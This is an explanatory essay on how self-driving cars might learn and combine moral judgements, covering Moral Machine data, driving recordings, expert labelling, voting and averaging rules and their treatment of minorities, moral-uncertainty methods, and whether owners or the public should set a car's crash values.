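In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) tested written versions on 274 people with advanced degrees in philosophy, the most critical audience they could think of. They found that a better character, a lawful action and a good outcome each made the situation significantly more acceptable. Some of these parts also interacted, so the effect of one depended on another. A network that added up three separate scores would miss these interactions.

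Pflanzer and colleagues had expected deontologists to care more about rules and utilitarians more about outcomes, but found no such difference. In NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?*, Dubljević says that philosophers of every school reached the same conclusions and that "we can generalize the findings". That goes too far, because a study that divides 274 people among three schools can miss a moderate difference between them, and even perfect agreement among philosophers wouldn't show that taxi drivers or cyclists agree with them. Pflanzer and colleagues recommend testing other populations, and Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues have since studied lay people as well as ethicists in *Goodness behind a wheel* (2026), using text, video clips and immersive simulations.

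Applying the ratings to a car is a bigger difficulty. The scenarios describe human drivers, who can be caring or abusive parents, and a self-driving car can't be either. At most, the reason for the trip could stand in for the agent's intention. The car also has to act before the consequence occurs, so it would have to use a probability instead.

Suppose, for illustration, that people rate a driver who runs a red light 5 out of 10 if nothing happens and 1 if there is a crash. If running the light causes a crash one time in a thousand, the expected rating is 0.999 × 5 + 0.001 × 1 = 4.996, so the risk of a crash lowers the rating by only 0.004 points. A scale from 1 to 10 cannot represent a crash as thousands of times worse than a delay. A module could learn from the ratings how much people object to breaking the rule, but it would need another source to learn how much weight to give small risks.

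### Recordings of human drivers

Carmakers have enormous amounts of recorded driving. Unlike survey answers, these recordings show what people did when the danger was real, and they contain the distances and speeds that a car's planning software needs. Ashok Elluswamy's claim that human data gives Tesla's cars human values is based on these recordings.

A recording shows what a driver did but not whether the driver would defend it. A driver who passes a cyclist at 1.2 metres may have judged that distance safe, been in a hurry, or been looking at a phone, and all three produce the same training example. Bad driving is also common enough to matter. Sütfeld and colleagues cite German figures showing that drivers' misconduct caused 67 per cent of accidents with injuries in 2015.

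Bad driving habits also cause too few collisions for training to correct them. In the invented figures used earlier for passing a cyclist, a distance of 1.2 metres led to 5 collisions per million passes. A set of 100,000 such passes would contain half a collision on average and have about a 61 per cent chance of containing none. A network trained on those recordings would probably not learn that the distance is risky.

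Awad and colleagues go further and argue that what drivers do in a crash is irrelevant to what cars should do. They want to know what people think best "from the comfort of an armchair", because a programmer can make a car do what people would like to do instead of what they do on impulse. The Osnabrück results support this for emergencies, since extreme time pressure mostly made choices less consistent. The argument is weaker for everyday driving, where someone who has overtaken cyclists for twenty years may know more about how much room to leave than they could explain.

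A developer could keep only the recordings of careful drivers, but would first have to decide what counts as careful. If careful means having few collisions, the network may learn to protect the car but still frighten cyclists. It might be better to show the recordings to people, including cyclists, and ask which ways of passing a cyclist they find acceptable. The network would then learn from their judgments instead of copying the drivers.

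### Labels from experts

Experts could also label recordings using a codebook, a document that defines each label and explains how to apply it. A codebook for overtaking cyclists might classify a pass as unacceptable if the cyclist has to brake or steer away, and allow crossing a solid line only if the driver can see far enough ahead. The Ethical Decision Head's two raters relied on ordinary intuition, and the philosophers in the 2025 study gave their own expert opinions. Labellers using a codebook are meant to set their opinions aside and apply a shared standard.

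Developers can check whether the definitions are clear by having two experts label the same recordings. Suppose they agree on 85 of 100 passes, and each calls 80 of them acceptable. Two people who labelled at random in those proportions would agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53.

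The experts achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance, which would be a reason to improve the definitions. But even a kappa of 1 would show only that they applied the codebook in the same way. If the codebook classed a terrifying but legal pass as acceptable, they would all label it wrongly.

The network learns the moral values of whoever wrote the codebook. People can inspect those values before training, which survey answers and recordings don't allow. The codebook also reduces the need for a network, because an engineer can put a definition that uses only distance and speed straight into the planner. Expert labels are most useful when applying the definition takes judgement, such as deciding whether a cyclist looked intimidated.

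### Would the same person answer the same way again?

Training on verdicts assumes that people have fairly stable views. The direct test is to show the same person the same dilemma again some weeks later, with the two sides swapped so they can't rely on remembering which button they pressed. The Moral Machine doesn't provide this test, because it draws its dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities and a player is extremely unlikely to see the same one twice. Awad and colleagues found that average preferences stayed the same regardless of the order of the dilemmas or the side of the screen on which a group appeared, but averages can also stay the same when individuals change their minds in opposite directions and the changes cancel out.

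The sliders provide a little evidence about individuals. More than 99 per cent of the players who saw them moved at least one away from the position the software had estimated from their choices. But 13 choices give only a rough estimate of nine preferences, so moving a slider doesn't show that a player was inconsistent. The disagreement over social status is stronger evidence, because people's choices favoured one group while their stated preference was for equality. In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues accept that people may still have unsettled and "fragmented, inconsistent preferences" about self-driving cars.

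Slips alone would make some answers change. If people with firm views slip as often as the Osnabrück drivers did when one lane was empty, and each slip is independent, the chance of giving the same answer twice is

(1 − e)² + e²,

where e is the slip rate. That gives 95 per cent with four seconds to decide and 79 per cent with one second. A developer can reduce this kind of error by collecting more answers. If five people share a view and each slips 12 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong only about 1.4 per cent of the time.

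Collecting more answers doesn't help when people change their minds for a reason. Someone might choose to save the child on Monday, then read an argument for equal treatment and on Friday refuse to choose by age. An average of the two answers would match neither view. Ross's emphasis on considered convictions suggests using Friday's answer, but the developer would need to have asked twice and recorded the person's reasons.

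### What each source could teach

| Source | What a network could learn | What it could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | Whom people spare when they must choose, and how this varies by country | Whether they want the feature to count at all, or how to weigh small risks |
| Questions with an equal-treatment option | Which features people want a car to ignore | How to choose when every option harms someone |
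| Virtual-reality driving | Which obstacle people avoid from the driver's seat, and how often they slip | What they would do in real danger |
| Agent-deed-consequence ratings | How acceptable people find everyday driving, and why | How much worse a crash is than a delay |
| Recorded driving | Realistic speeds, gaps and reactions | Whether anyone endorses them |
| Expert labels | How to apply a written standard to messy cases | Whether the standard is right |

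A car could not learn from any one of these sources whether to pass the cyclist at 1.2 or 1.5 metres. Recordings show how closely drivers pass cyclists but not whether those distances are acceptable, and none of the Moral Machine's millions of judgments concern passing distance. Krügel and Uhl's experiment, in which people positioned a car between two other road users, comes closer because it directly tests people's judgments about risk.

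A developer could combine these approaches by taking recordings of cars passing cyclists, estimating the danger to each person, and asking cyclists, drivers and passengers to judge each pass. The developer would need to include an option for treating everyone alike and ask some questions twice. This would give the network examples of the choices it has to make and show the developer how often cyclists and drivers disagree about the same pass.

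## How can conflicting verdicts be combined into one decision?

A developer needs an aggregation rule to turn people's conflicting verdicts into one decision. The best-known proposal for self-driving cars fits a model to each person's answers, averages the models and picks the option with the highest average score. This is fast enough for an emergency, but it tends to decide less than a proportionate share of disputed cases in a minority's favor. Other rules treat minorities better or are harder to manipulate, but they have other drawbacks.

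### A vote among 1.3 million models

Ethicists have argued for centuries without agreeing on principles that a programmer could write down. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed to let society's opinions stand in for the missing principles. Their system has four steps:

1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers used 18,254,285 answers that 1,303,778 people had given to the Moral Machine, about 14 each.
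2. A program fits a separate preference model to each voter's answers.
3. The program averages all the models into one. It does this in advance, because a car in an emergency can't consult a million models.
4. On the road, the car scores its remaining options with the averaged model and takes the highest.

The fourth step applies only if the car has no technical way out of the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what to do.

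The system describes each outcome with 23 numbers. They cover whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 types of character, and how many there are in total. A voter's model has a weight for each number:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₃x₂₃.

People don't always choose consistently, so the model adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve, to every score. If one outcome scores 1 point more than another, the model predicts that the voter will choose it 84 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula is similar but would give 73 per cent.

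Each player's 14 answers are too few to determine the 23 weights in that player's model. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the individual models may be poor, but expect much of the error to cancel when the models are averaged. Averaging won't remove a mistake that most players make in the same direction. The researchers also point to a later method that assumes players' weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help estimate each player's weights.

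Averaging the weights also gives more predictable voters more influence. Someone who always spares the young gets a larger weight for youth than someone who usually does, and so shifts the average more.

### Why the car doesn't need to hold a vote

Many voting rules can choose among several options. Plurality counts first-place votes, the Borda count awards points for each position in a voter's ranking, and Copeland's rule counts how many rivals an option beats head to head. These rules can pick different winners from the same votes. They can also be slow to apply, since ten options have more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

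Noothigattu and colleagues avoid both problems with a property called swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that puts A above B is at least as common among the voters as the same ranking with A and B swapped. With three options, ABC must be at least as common as BAC, ACB as BCA, and CAB as CBA.

Swap-dominance is a demanding condition. The researchers prove that when option A swap-dominates option B, any rule that accepts B must also accept A, provided the rule treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. They also prove that, in a model with bell-curve noise, the option with the highest score swap-dominates all the others. The car therefore only has to calculate one score per option and take the highest, a choice that plurality, Borda and Copeland would all accept.

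The decisions are also stable under Borda or Copeland: removing a losing option doesn't change the winner. Votes don't generally have this property. Suppose one voter ranks five options X, U, V, Y, W and another ranks them Y, W, X, U, V. X wins the Borda count by 6 points to Y's 5. If U and V are removed, Y wins by 3 to 2. A car would be hard to defend if its choice between two paths depended on whether it had also considered a third path that lost.

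But these proofs apply to the averaged model, not to the million people it summarises. The averaged model behaves like a crowd of slightly inconsistent copies of one person, so most voting rules agree on what that crowd would choose. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory would not apply if they summarised the public as a mixture of several models. The averaging in the third step therefore resolves the conflict between voters before the car applies any voting rule.

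### What the accuracy tests measured

The researchers first tested the system on invented voters whose true weights they knew. With 20 voters and five options, the fitted models picked the same winner as the true weights in 84.3 per cent of cases after 30 comparisons per voter, and in 92.4 per cent after 100. In a separate test, they replaced the true individual models with their average. The average picked the same winner as a Borda count among the individual models up to 93.9 per cent of the time, and agreement was highest with large numbers of voters.

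Only the averaging could be tested on the Moral Machine data. In a test of 3,000 cases, the averaged model made the same choice as a Borda count among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten.

Averaging therefore loses little compared with a vote among the models. The test doesn't show that the models represent the voters, because nobody knows how those 1.3 million people would have voted on the new cases. It also doesn't show that the decisions are morally right. A related project, in which the Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue worked with researchers on a similar system for allocating donated food, had much better data. Its voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many of them answered up to 100 comparisons, and their models predicted roughly 90 per cent of their choices correctly.

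### A minority's share of the disputes

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examine how averaging affects people who disagree with the majority. They imagine a population of two groups, in which everyone in a group has the same weights, and ask how often the smaller group gets its way when the two disagree.

When there are only two features, a group's weights can be drawn as an arrow on a page. Suppose the first feature measures how far an outcome favours pedestrians over passengers, and the second how far it favours the young over the old. A majority of 70 per cent cares only about the first, so its weights are (1, 0). The other 30 per cent care only about the second, so their weights are (0, 1). The two arrows have the same length and are at right angles, and their average, weighted by group size, is (0.7, 0.3).

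Feffer and colleagues assume that the difference between two outcomes is equally likely to point in any direction. The chance that two arrows rank a pair of outcomes differently is then the angle between them divided by 180°, so these groups disagree half the time. It follows that

minority's share of disputes = (angle from majority to average) / (angle from majority to minority).

The average lies arctan(0.3 / 0.7) = 23.2° from the majority's arrow. The minority therefore wins 23.2 / 90, or about 26 per cent, of the disputes, although it makes up 30 per cent of the population.

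Now suppose that the minority wants to put passengers before pedestrians as well as favouring the young, with weights of (−0.87, 0.5). Its arrow is 150° from the majority's. The average is

0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−0.87, 0.5) = (0.44, 0.15),

which lies arctan(0.15 / 0.44) = 18.8° from the majority. The minority's share is 18.8 / 150, or about 12.5 per cent.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Angle from majority to average | Disputes the minority wins |
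|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

As the groups disagree more, there are more disputes and the minority wins a smaller share of them, because opposing weights cancel out.

Real groups aren't uniform, but Feffer and colleagues say they used uniform groups only to expose the problem, which would remain in a more varied population. How serious it is depends on how much people disagree. Countries in the Moral Machine data mostly favoured the same characters, so the angles between them may be small, and averaging would then give a minority almost its full share. The test also suggests this, because the average departed from a majority vote in only 1.8 per cent of cases. In the right-angle example, it would do so in about 13 per cent of all cases (26 per cent of the disputed half).

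The objection also depends on the alternative to averaging. If the two groups voted on each case, the majority would win every dispute. Averaging gives the minority less than a proportional share but more than majority voting does.

### When groups misreport their preferences

So far both groups have reported their real preferences. Feffer and colleagues also let each group report any arrow of length 1, even if it misstates those preferences. They prove that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that gives the average exactly the direction the majority wants.

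In the right-angle example, the majority would report (0.90, −0.43), as if it wanted to favour the old. The average is then 0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.63, 0), so youth no longer counts and the majority wins every dispute.

The minority can respond with a false report of its own. Feffer and colleagues therefore look for an equilibrium, a pair of reports where neither group could do better by changing its own. They prove that the majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium.

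A minority that makes up a share α of the population can turn the average by at most arcsin(α / (1 − α)), which is 25.4° when α is 0.3. An equilibrium then exists if the groups' true preferences are less than 180° − 25.4° = 154.6° apart. Otherwise, at least one group always has a reason to change its report. At 150° there is an equilibrium, so the 12.5 per cent that the minority wins when everyone is honest would fall to zero.

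The proof treats each group as a single player. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members wouldn't need to coordinate, because they all want the same thing and could each work out the best report. That seems optimistic, because one person in a million barely moves the average, and Moral Machine players had no reason to expect their answers to control a car. A vote that determined how cars behave would be easier to corrupt, since a carmaker or an online campaign could tell thousands of people how to answer.

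### Medians and lotteries

Taking the median of each weight instead of the average makes exaggeration useless, because the middle value stays the same when an extreme voter becomes more extreme. No individual gains by lying, though a coordinated group still might. But using the median also reduces the minority's influence. In the 70/30 example, the median of each weight is the majority's value, so the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

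Another version, the geometric median, is the point with the smallest total distance to all the voters' weights. In this example it is also the majority's position. Individual voters can sometimes manipulate the geometric median.

A developer could instead draw one voter at random and apply that person's weights. A minority of 30 per cent would win 30 per cent of disputes on average. Nobody would gain by lying, because the developer applies the chosen voter's report unchanged. Feffer and colleagues cite economists who found such methods unattractive because they leave too much to chance and ignore everyone except the person drawn.

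For cars, the effects of the draw depend heavily on how often it takes place. A single draw for a whole fleet would give someone with very unusual views a small chance of governing every car in it. With a new draw for each emergency, the results would average out over the fleet, but two pedestrians in identical situations could get opposite treatment by chance.

### Taking turns

In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) achieve proportional influence without a lottery by spreading it across a series of decisions. One of their rules, Sequential Phragmén, divides 1 point per decision among the people who support the chosen option. It picks the option that keeps the highest resulting total among its supporters as low as possible.

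Suppose ten voters split seven to three in each of ten disputes. A win adds 1/7 of a point to the total of each majority member, or 1/3 to that of each minority member. Each dispute goes to the side whose members would have the lower total after winning it. The majority wins the first two disputes, which brings its members to 2/7. A third win would bring them to 3/7, more than the 1/3 that minority members would have after one win, so the minority wins the third dispute. After ten disputes, the majority has won seven and the minority three.

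Chandak and colleagues tested several proportional rules on Moral Machine data. They fitted one model for each of 197 countries and had the models vote in 100 rounds, with options designed to make the countries disagree. They also trained a single combined model on the same number of answers from every country, but this didn't give the countries equal influence. The combined model chose the most popular option in 84 per cent of rounds, much as a simple vote would. The proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly and did better for the less satisfied countries. The researchers call the experiment small and say it doesn't show that such models are ready to automate moral reasoning.

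These proportional rules can also meet their guarantee while a minority loses every dispute. A group that makes up 30 per cent of voters and always agrees among itself is guaranteed to get its way in at least 30 per cent of decisions, but decisions that everybody wanted count towards that share. If the group agrees with the majority half the time, it already has more than its guaranteed share without winning any disputes. Voters can also manipulate any such rule by misreporting what they want.

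Taking turns works well for a university department that hires one person a year, one of Chandak and colleagues' examples, but less well for crashes. Whether a car protected a cyclist would depend on which group had won the previous disputes, and an injured cyclist could reasonably complain that other people's crashes had decided her case.

### One set of votes, two winners

Even if nobody lies and every vote counts equally, it can be unclear which option the voters prefer. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, look for rules whose results come as close as possible to an approximate ethical principle that society as a whole could be said to accept. They consider two ways one option can be better than another, by winning a head-to-head vote or by holding higher positions across all the voters' rankings.

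One of their examples has the proportions of 11 voters choosing among three options. Here it is applied to the cyclist scene.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Pass at 1.2 m | Pass at 1.5 m | Stay behind |
| 2 | Pass at 1.5 m | Pass at 1.2 m | Stay behind |
| 3 | Pass at 1.5 m | Stay behind | Pass at 1.2 m |
| 2 | Stay behind | Pass at 1.2 m | Pass at 1.5 m |

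The last two voters might mainly want the car to keep out of the oncoming lane. Passing at 1.2 metres beats each of the other options head to head, by six votes to five. But passing at 1.5 metres wins the Borda count by 14 points to 12, because five voters rank it first and nine rank it in their top two, compared with four and eight for passing at 1.2 metres. Both counts are correct, so the cyclist's clearance depends on which one the developer uses.

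Fioravanti and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears when the preferences come from certain standard statistical models, including the one in the 2017 voting system. Many rules then choose the same option and keep choosing it when other options drop out. The researchers find this encouraging because a designer could justify a decision by the good properties of many rules at once. However, this consistency comes with some loss of fidelity to the voters, because the agreement comes from the shape of the model and the 11 people in the table would still disagree. The researchers leave strategic voting to future work.

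### Giving the votes to moral theories

A developer could also combine the verdicts of moral theories instead of those of people. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) reports that Bogosian argued against building a machine on a single theory because moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate, and because any one of the many rival theories is unlikely to be right.

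The usual proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Each theory gives every action a number for how good or bad it is, and each theory has a credence, a weight between 0 and 1 for how much confidence or support it has. The machine multiplies each theory's number for an action by that theory's credence, adds the results and takes the action with the highest total. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) adapts this idea to trained policies, using a single policy that compromises among the theories.

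This protects minority theories, sometimes far too much. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. A collapsed person in the right room will die without help. The left room has four residents, but there is only a 50 per cent chance they are at home.

| Room | Utilitarian score (credence 0.99) | Deontological score (credence 0.01) | Weighted total |
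|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right because the scores from a theory with 1 per cent of the credence are much larger than the others. Szabo and colleagues call this fanaticism. They would replace the weighted sum with a weighted median, which sends the robot left, or with an average that leaves out the most extreme scores. The median prevents fanaticism entirely, but it also means that any theory with more than half of the credence determines every decision. Chandak and colleagues suggest that their proportional rules could instead imitate Nick Bostrom's imaginary parliament, in which each theory has seats in proportion to its credence.

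Expected choiceworthiness is calculated in the same way as the average of voters' weights, with theories in place of groups. Feffer and colleagues gave both groups arrows of equal length, and the minority won too little. In the robot example, the deontological theory has a far longer arrow and wins with 1 per cent support. The result therefore depends on a common scale, on which one unit means the same under every theory. Szabo and colleagues assume such a scale exists. They object to shrinking the large numbers because some prohibitions, such as that on torture, are supposed to carry extreme weight. Choosing the scale is a value judgement, like choosing the weights in the Munich planner's cost function.

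Credences could also change with the situation. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, treat a theory's credence as the share of people who endorse it, and argue that a share measured in a survey may not suit situations on the road. In one of their examples, survey respondents want a car in a tunnel to swerve into the wall and kill its passenger instead of three pedestrians. The real tunnel is wide enough for the car to slide along the wall, which might injure the passenger and seriously injure one pedestrian. Szabo and Modgil would then give less weight to the utilitarian verdict that the car should kill its passenger, because with the other option available, that sacrifice goes beyond what morality requires.

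Letting a theory's credence vary by action can violate a principle that few people would question: if every theory ranks one action highest, the combined decision should too. Suppose that a utilitarian and a deontological theory each have a credence of 0.5. Swerving scores 10 under the utilitarian theory and 2 under the deontological one, while braking scores 9 and 1. Both theories rank swerving higher, and it wins by 6 to 5. If the car can't predict well where a swerve would end, its designers might cut the utilitarian credence for that action to 0.1. Swerving then scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, while braking still scores 5, so the car brakes even though both theories rank swerving higher.

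Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined, and don't think it is necessarily a fault. A utilitarian could reply that uncertainty about the swerve should already have lowered its score of 10, so lowering the credence as well counts the same uncertainty twice.

### Why the choice of rule is a moral choice

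The table shows how the rules treat the 30 per cent minority in the right-angle example.

| Rule | Disputes the minority wins | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each case | 0% | The larger number in every case | Any influence for a permanent minority |
| Averaging, with honest reports | 26% | Speed and some compromise | A proportional share |
| Averaging, with strategic reports | 0% | Speed | Compromise |
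| Median of each weight | 0% | Resistance to individual lies | Any influence for the minority |
| Randomly chosen voter | 30% on average | Proportional influence and honesty | Predictability |
| Taking turns | 30% if every case is disputed | Proportional influence over time | Equal treatment of identical cases |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 0 to 100%, depending on the scale | The strength of each view | Protection from extreme views |

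An accuracy test can't identify the best rule in this table, because the tester has to choose a rule to define the right answers. Noothigattu and colleagues used the Borda count, which is the same as a majority vote when there are only two options. Their 98.2 per cent accuracy is a good result if the majority should win each case, but someone who thinks a 30 per cent minority should win 30 per cent of disputes would consider some of the answers scored as correct to be errors.

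A developer who picks a rule therefore takes a position on whether strong feelings should count for more than mild ones, whether a permanent minority should sometimes win, and whether chance may decide who gets hurt. Putting the rule to a vote doesn't avoid this choice, since somebody would have to decide how to count that vote. Feffer and colleagues recommend that people also discuss their differences. That might leave fewer disputes for any rule to settle, though the researchers don't test this.

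These rules also require deciding who votes and how much each vote counts. Where drivers outnumber cyclists, giving each person one vote could let drivers set the passing distance, even though cyclists bear most of the danger. Suryana and colleagues' supervisor uses one score for the driver and one for the cyclist, regardless of how many drivers and cyclists there are.

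## Should the owner, the public or a moral principle set the car's values?

In a set of American surveys, most people thought a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, but they were reluctant to buy one that would. If owners could choose, many would probably protect themselves, and everyone could end up less safe than under one impartial rule. This is a good argument for a common rule, but a weaker one for any particular rule. Public opinion is useful evidence of what people will accept, though it can't show that a rule is right. The main moral principles disagree about some crashes and agree more often about ordinary driving.

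### Approving of a car and buying it

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan put the question to 1,928 Americans in six online surveys in 2015. They paid participants 25 cents each and recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so the sample doesn't represent the country. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* is an annotated edition of their 2016 paper.

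In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 people said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated how engineers should program cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger for a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of pedestrians.

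People answered differently when asked about buying a car. In the third survey, participants imagined themselves in the car with a companion, in some versions a family member. Even with a family member in the car, they rated the sacrifice as fairly moral, at about 60 out of 100. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them by killing 10 or 20 pedestrians.

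In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each person is tempted to let others do it.

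Governments often solve such problems by making cooperation compulsory, but participants disliked that idea too. In the fifth survey, support for legally requiring a car to sacrifice its passenger to save ten people averaged about 40 out of 100, and it was lower in the other scenarios. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one. The third survey found a similar drop without mentioning a law, so people may have objected more to the risk of being sacrificed than to the government requiring it.

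Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law of this kind could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays the switch to safer cars. Suppose, with invented figures, that self-driving cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year and an impartial crash setting would prevent 50 more. A one-year delay would cancel 200 years of benefit from the setting. But the warning depends on people acting on their survey answers, which the researchers note reflect public feeling at the very beginning of a new issue. Someone who hails a driverless taxi also doesn't buy the car, and might never ask how it behaves in a crash.

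Other studies give mixed evidence of how selfish people are. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* cites a poll in which 64 per cent of participants said they would sacrifice even a child to save themselves. The Moral Machine's sliders and Krügel and Uhl's lane-position study suggest that people are more even-handed, but neither repeated the question about buying a car, so neither overturns the 2016 result.

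### The ethical knob

One response is to let people choose their car's values. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a control with three settings. In egoistic mode, the car always saves its passengers. In altruistic mode, it always saves the other people. In impartial mode, every life counts the same and the car minimises deaths.

Contissa and colleagues base much of their argument on law. A human driver who kills pedestrians to save their own life may be able to plead necessity, a defence for people who do harm to escape a serious danger they didn't create. A programmer is in no danger, and would find it hard to justify code that kills several people to save one. The defence might apply to a passenger who sets the knob, because their own life is at risk. The passenger could still have to pay compensation, and Contissa and colleagues expect the egoistic setting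 to cost more to insure.

Jason Millar argues on moral grounds that a machine that makes a moral choice for someone acts as that person's proxy, so the user, not the designer, should make the choice. It seems particularly bad to let a car company decide whether the user should die for a stranger. A knob that lets the user set the car's values also allows the choice to change with the trip. A mother might protect the car's occupants when her child is on board and choose the impartial setting when she is alone.

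Real crashes involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob with a continuous scale. Its position, x, is the weight of the passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight of another person's. When the car must endanger one or the other, it compares

cost of swerving = x × probability that the passenger dies

cost of staying on course = (1 − x) × probability that the other person dies

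and takes the cheaper option. At x = 0.6, the passenger's life counts one and a half times as much as the pedestrian's. If swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger and staying has a 90 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian, the costs are 0.30 and 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying is 70 per cent instead, staying costs 0.28 and the car stays on course. An impartial car would have swerved both times.

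With the knob set at x = 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian with certainty to spare its passenger a 10 per cent chance of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should accept this, and they leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow. They add that a manufacturer whose knob permits an illegal setting should share the liability.

That limit weakens the case for leaving the decision to owners, because someone else has to set it on behalf of pedestrians, who have no control over the knob. Bracanović objects that nobody can presume a pedestrian has agreed to die so that a passenger can live.

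### Why selfish owners might want a common rule

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that owners would be better off without the choice of their car's values. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides on their paper, gives their simplest example. Three people travel in two cars, and each person is equally likely to be in any seat. When only one car can be saved, an impartial rule sacrifices the car with one person in it, so one person dies. If each car instead protects its own occupants, and either is equally likely to be the one lost, an average of 1.5 people die. Each person's chance of dying is one in three under the impartial rule and one in two without it.

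An example with more cars shows more clearly why owners don't reach the better result by themselves. The table uses invented figures for one owner's yearly risk of dying in a crash, in deaths per million people.

| | Everyone else's car is impartial | Everyone else's car is self-protective |
|---|---|---|
| Your car is impartial | 8 | 11 |
| Your car is self-protective | 7 | 10 |

If everyone else has an impartial car, you can cut your risk from 8 to 7 by choosing a self-protective one. If everyone else has a self-protective car, the same choice cuts your risk from 11 to 10. So a self-protective car is safer for you whatever other people do. The same is true for them, but if everyone chooses a self-protective car, everyone's risk is 10, compared with 8 if everyone chooses an impartial one.

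This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everybody worse off. Bracanović reports that Gogoll and Müller think it would affect well-meaning owners too. Someone might accept a risk of 8 so that others are safer, but not a risk of 11 so that selfish owners can enjoy 7, and would eventually switch to the selfish setting. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require one setting in all cars: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

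### What the argument assumes

Dilemmas in which the setting changes the outcome may be so rare that the true figures are closer to 8.00 and 8.01 than to 8 and 10. In that case, owners would still face a prisoner's dilemma, but the state would have little reason to spend money on solving it.

The self-interest argument for an impartial rule also assumes that everyone is about equally likely to end up in every position. In reality, some people mostly walk, and they would gain more from the rule than car owners would. Someone who always drives alone might lose, because a car that minimises deaths tends to spare the fuller vehicle. If the rule raised that driver's risk from 10 to 10.5, self-interest would give them no reason to accept it, and the rule's defenders would have to appeal to fairness instead.

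A third assumption is that owners care only about their chance of survival. Some might accept a risk of 10 instead of 8 to keep control over a decision about their own life. Bracanović thinks a compulsory setting takes away people's moral agency just when they most need it. But a traffic light also overrides a driver's judgement at a dangerous moment, and most people accept that because others are in danger too.

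Finally, the rule mustn't keep people out of self-driving cars. Suppose that people who drive themselves have a risk of 30 per million. If the common rule led one person in ten to go on driving, the average risk would be

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 30 = 10.2,

which is worse than if everyone had a self-protective car. With these invented figures, the rule stops being worthwhile once it puts off more than about 9 per cent of people. This is the social dilemma surveys' warning in numerical form, and it is a question about behaviour that surveys alone can't answer.

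*Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) defends a hybrid of free choice and a compulsory setting, drawing on research into how the presentation of options affects people's choices. A state could cap the knob at x = 0.6, for example, or make the impartial setting the default. Insurers could also charge self-protective owners for the extra danger to others. A high enough charge would remove the advantage of choosing 7 over 8 without forbidding anything, although rich owners could then pay to avoid the common rule.

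### Does the public's preference have authority?

Someone has to write a common rule, and the democratic case for asking the public is that self-driving cars endanger cyclists and pedestrians who never chose to ride in one but have to share the roads with them. If experts could show which rule was right, the public might reasonably defer to them, but the experts disagree too.

Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, use Germany's ethics commission as an example. The commission's rules are clear on matters that few people dispute but inconclusive on how to balance passengers against pedestrians. Awad and colleagues don't blame the commission, because choosing between two sides that both have a good case is a heavy responsibility for a small group of experts.

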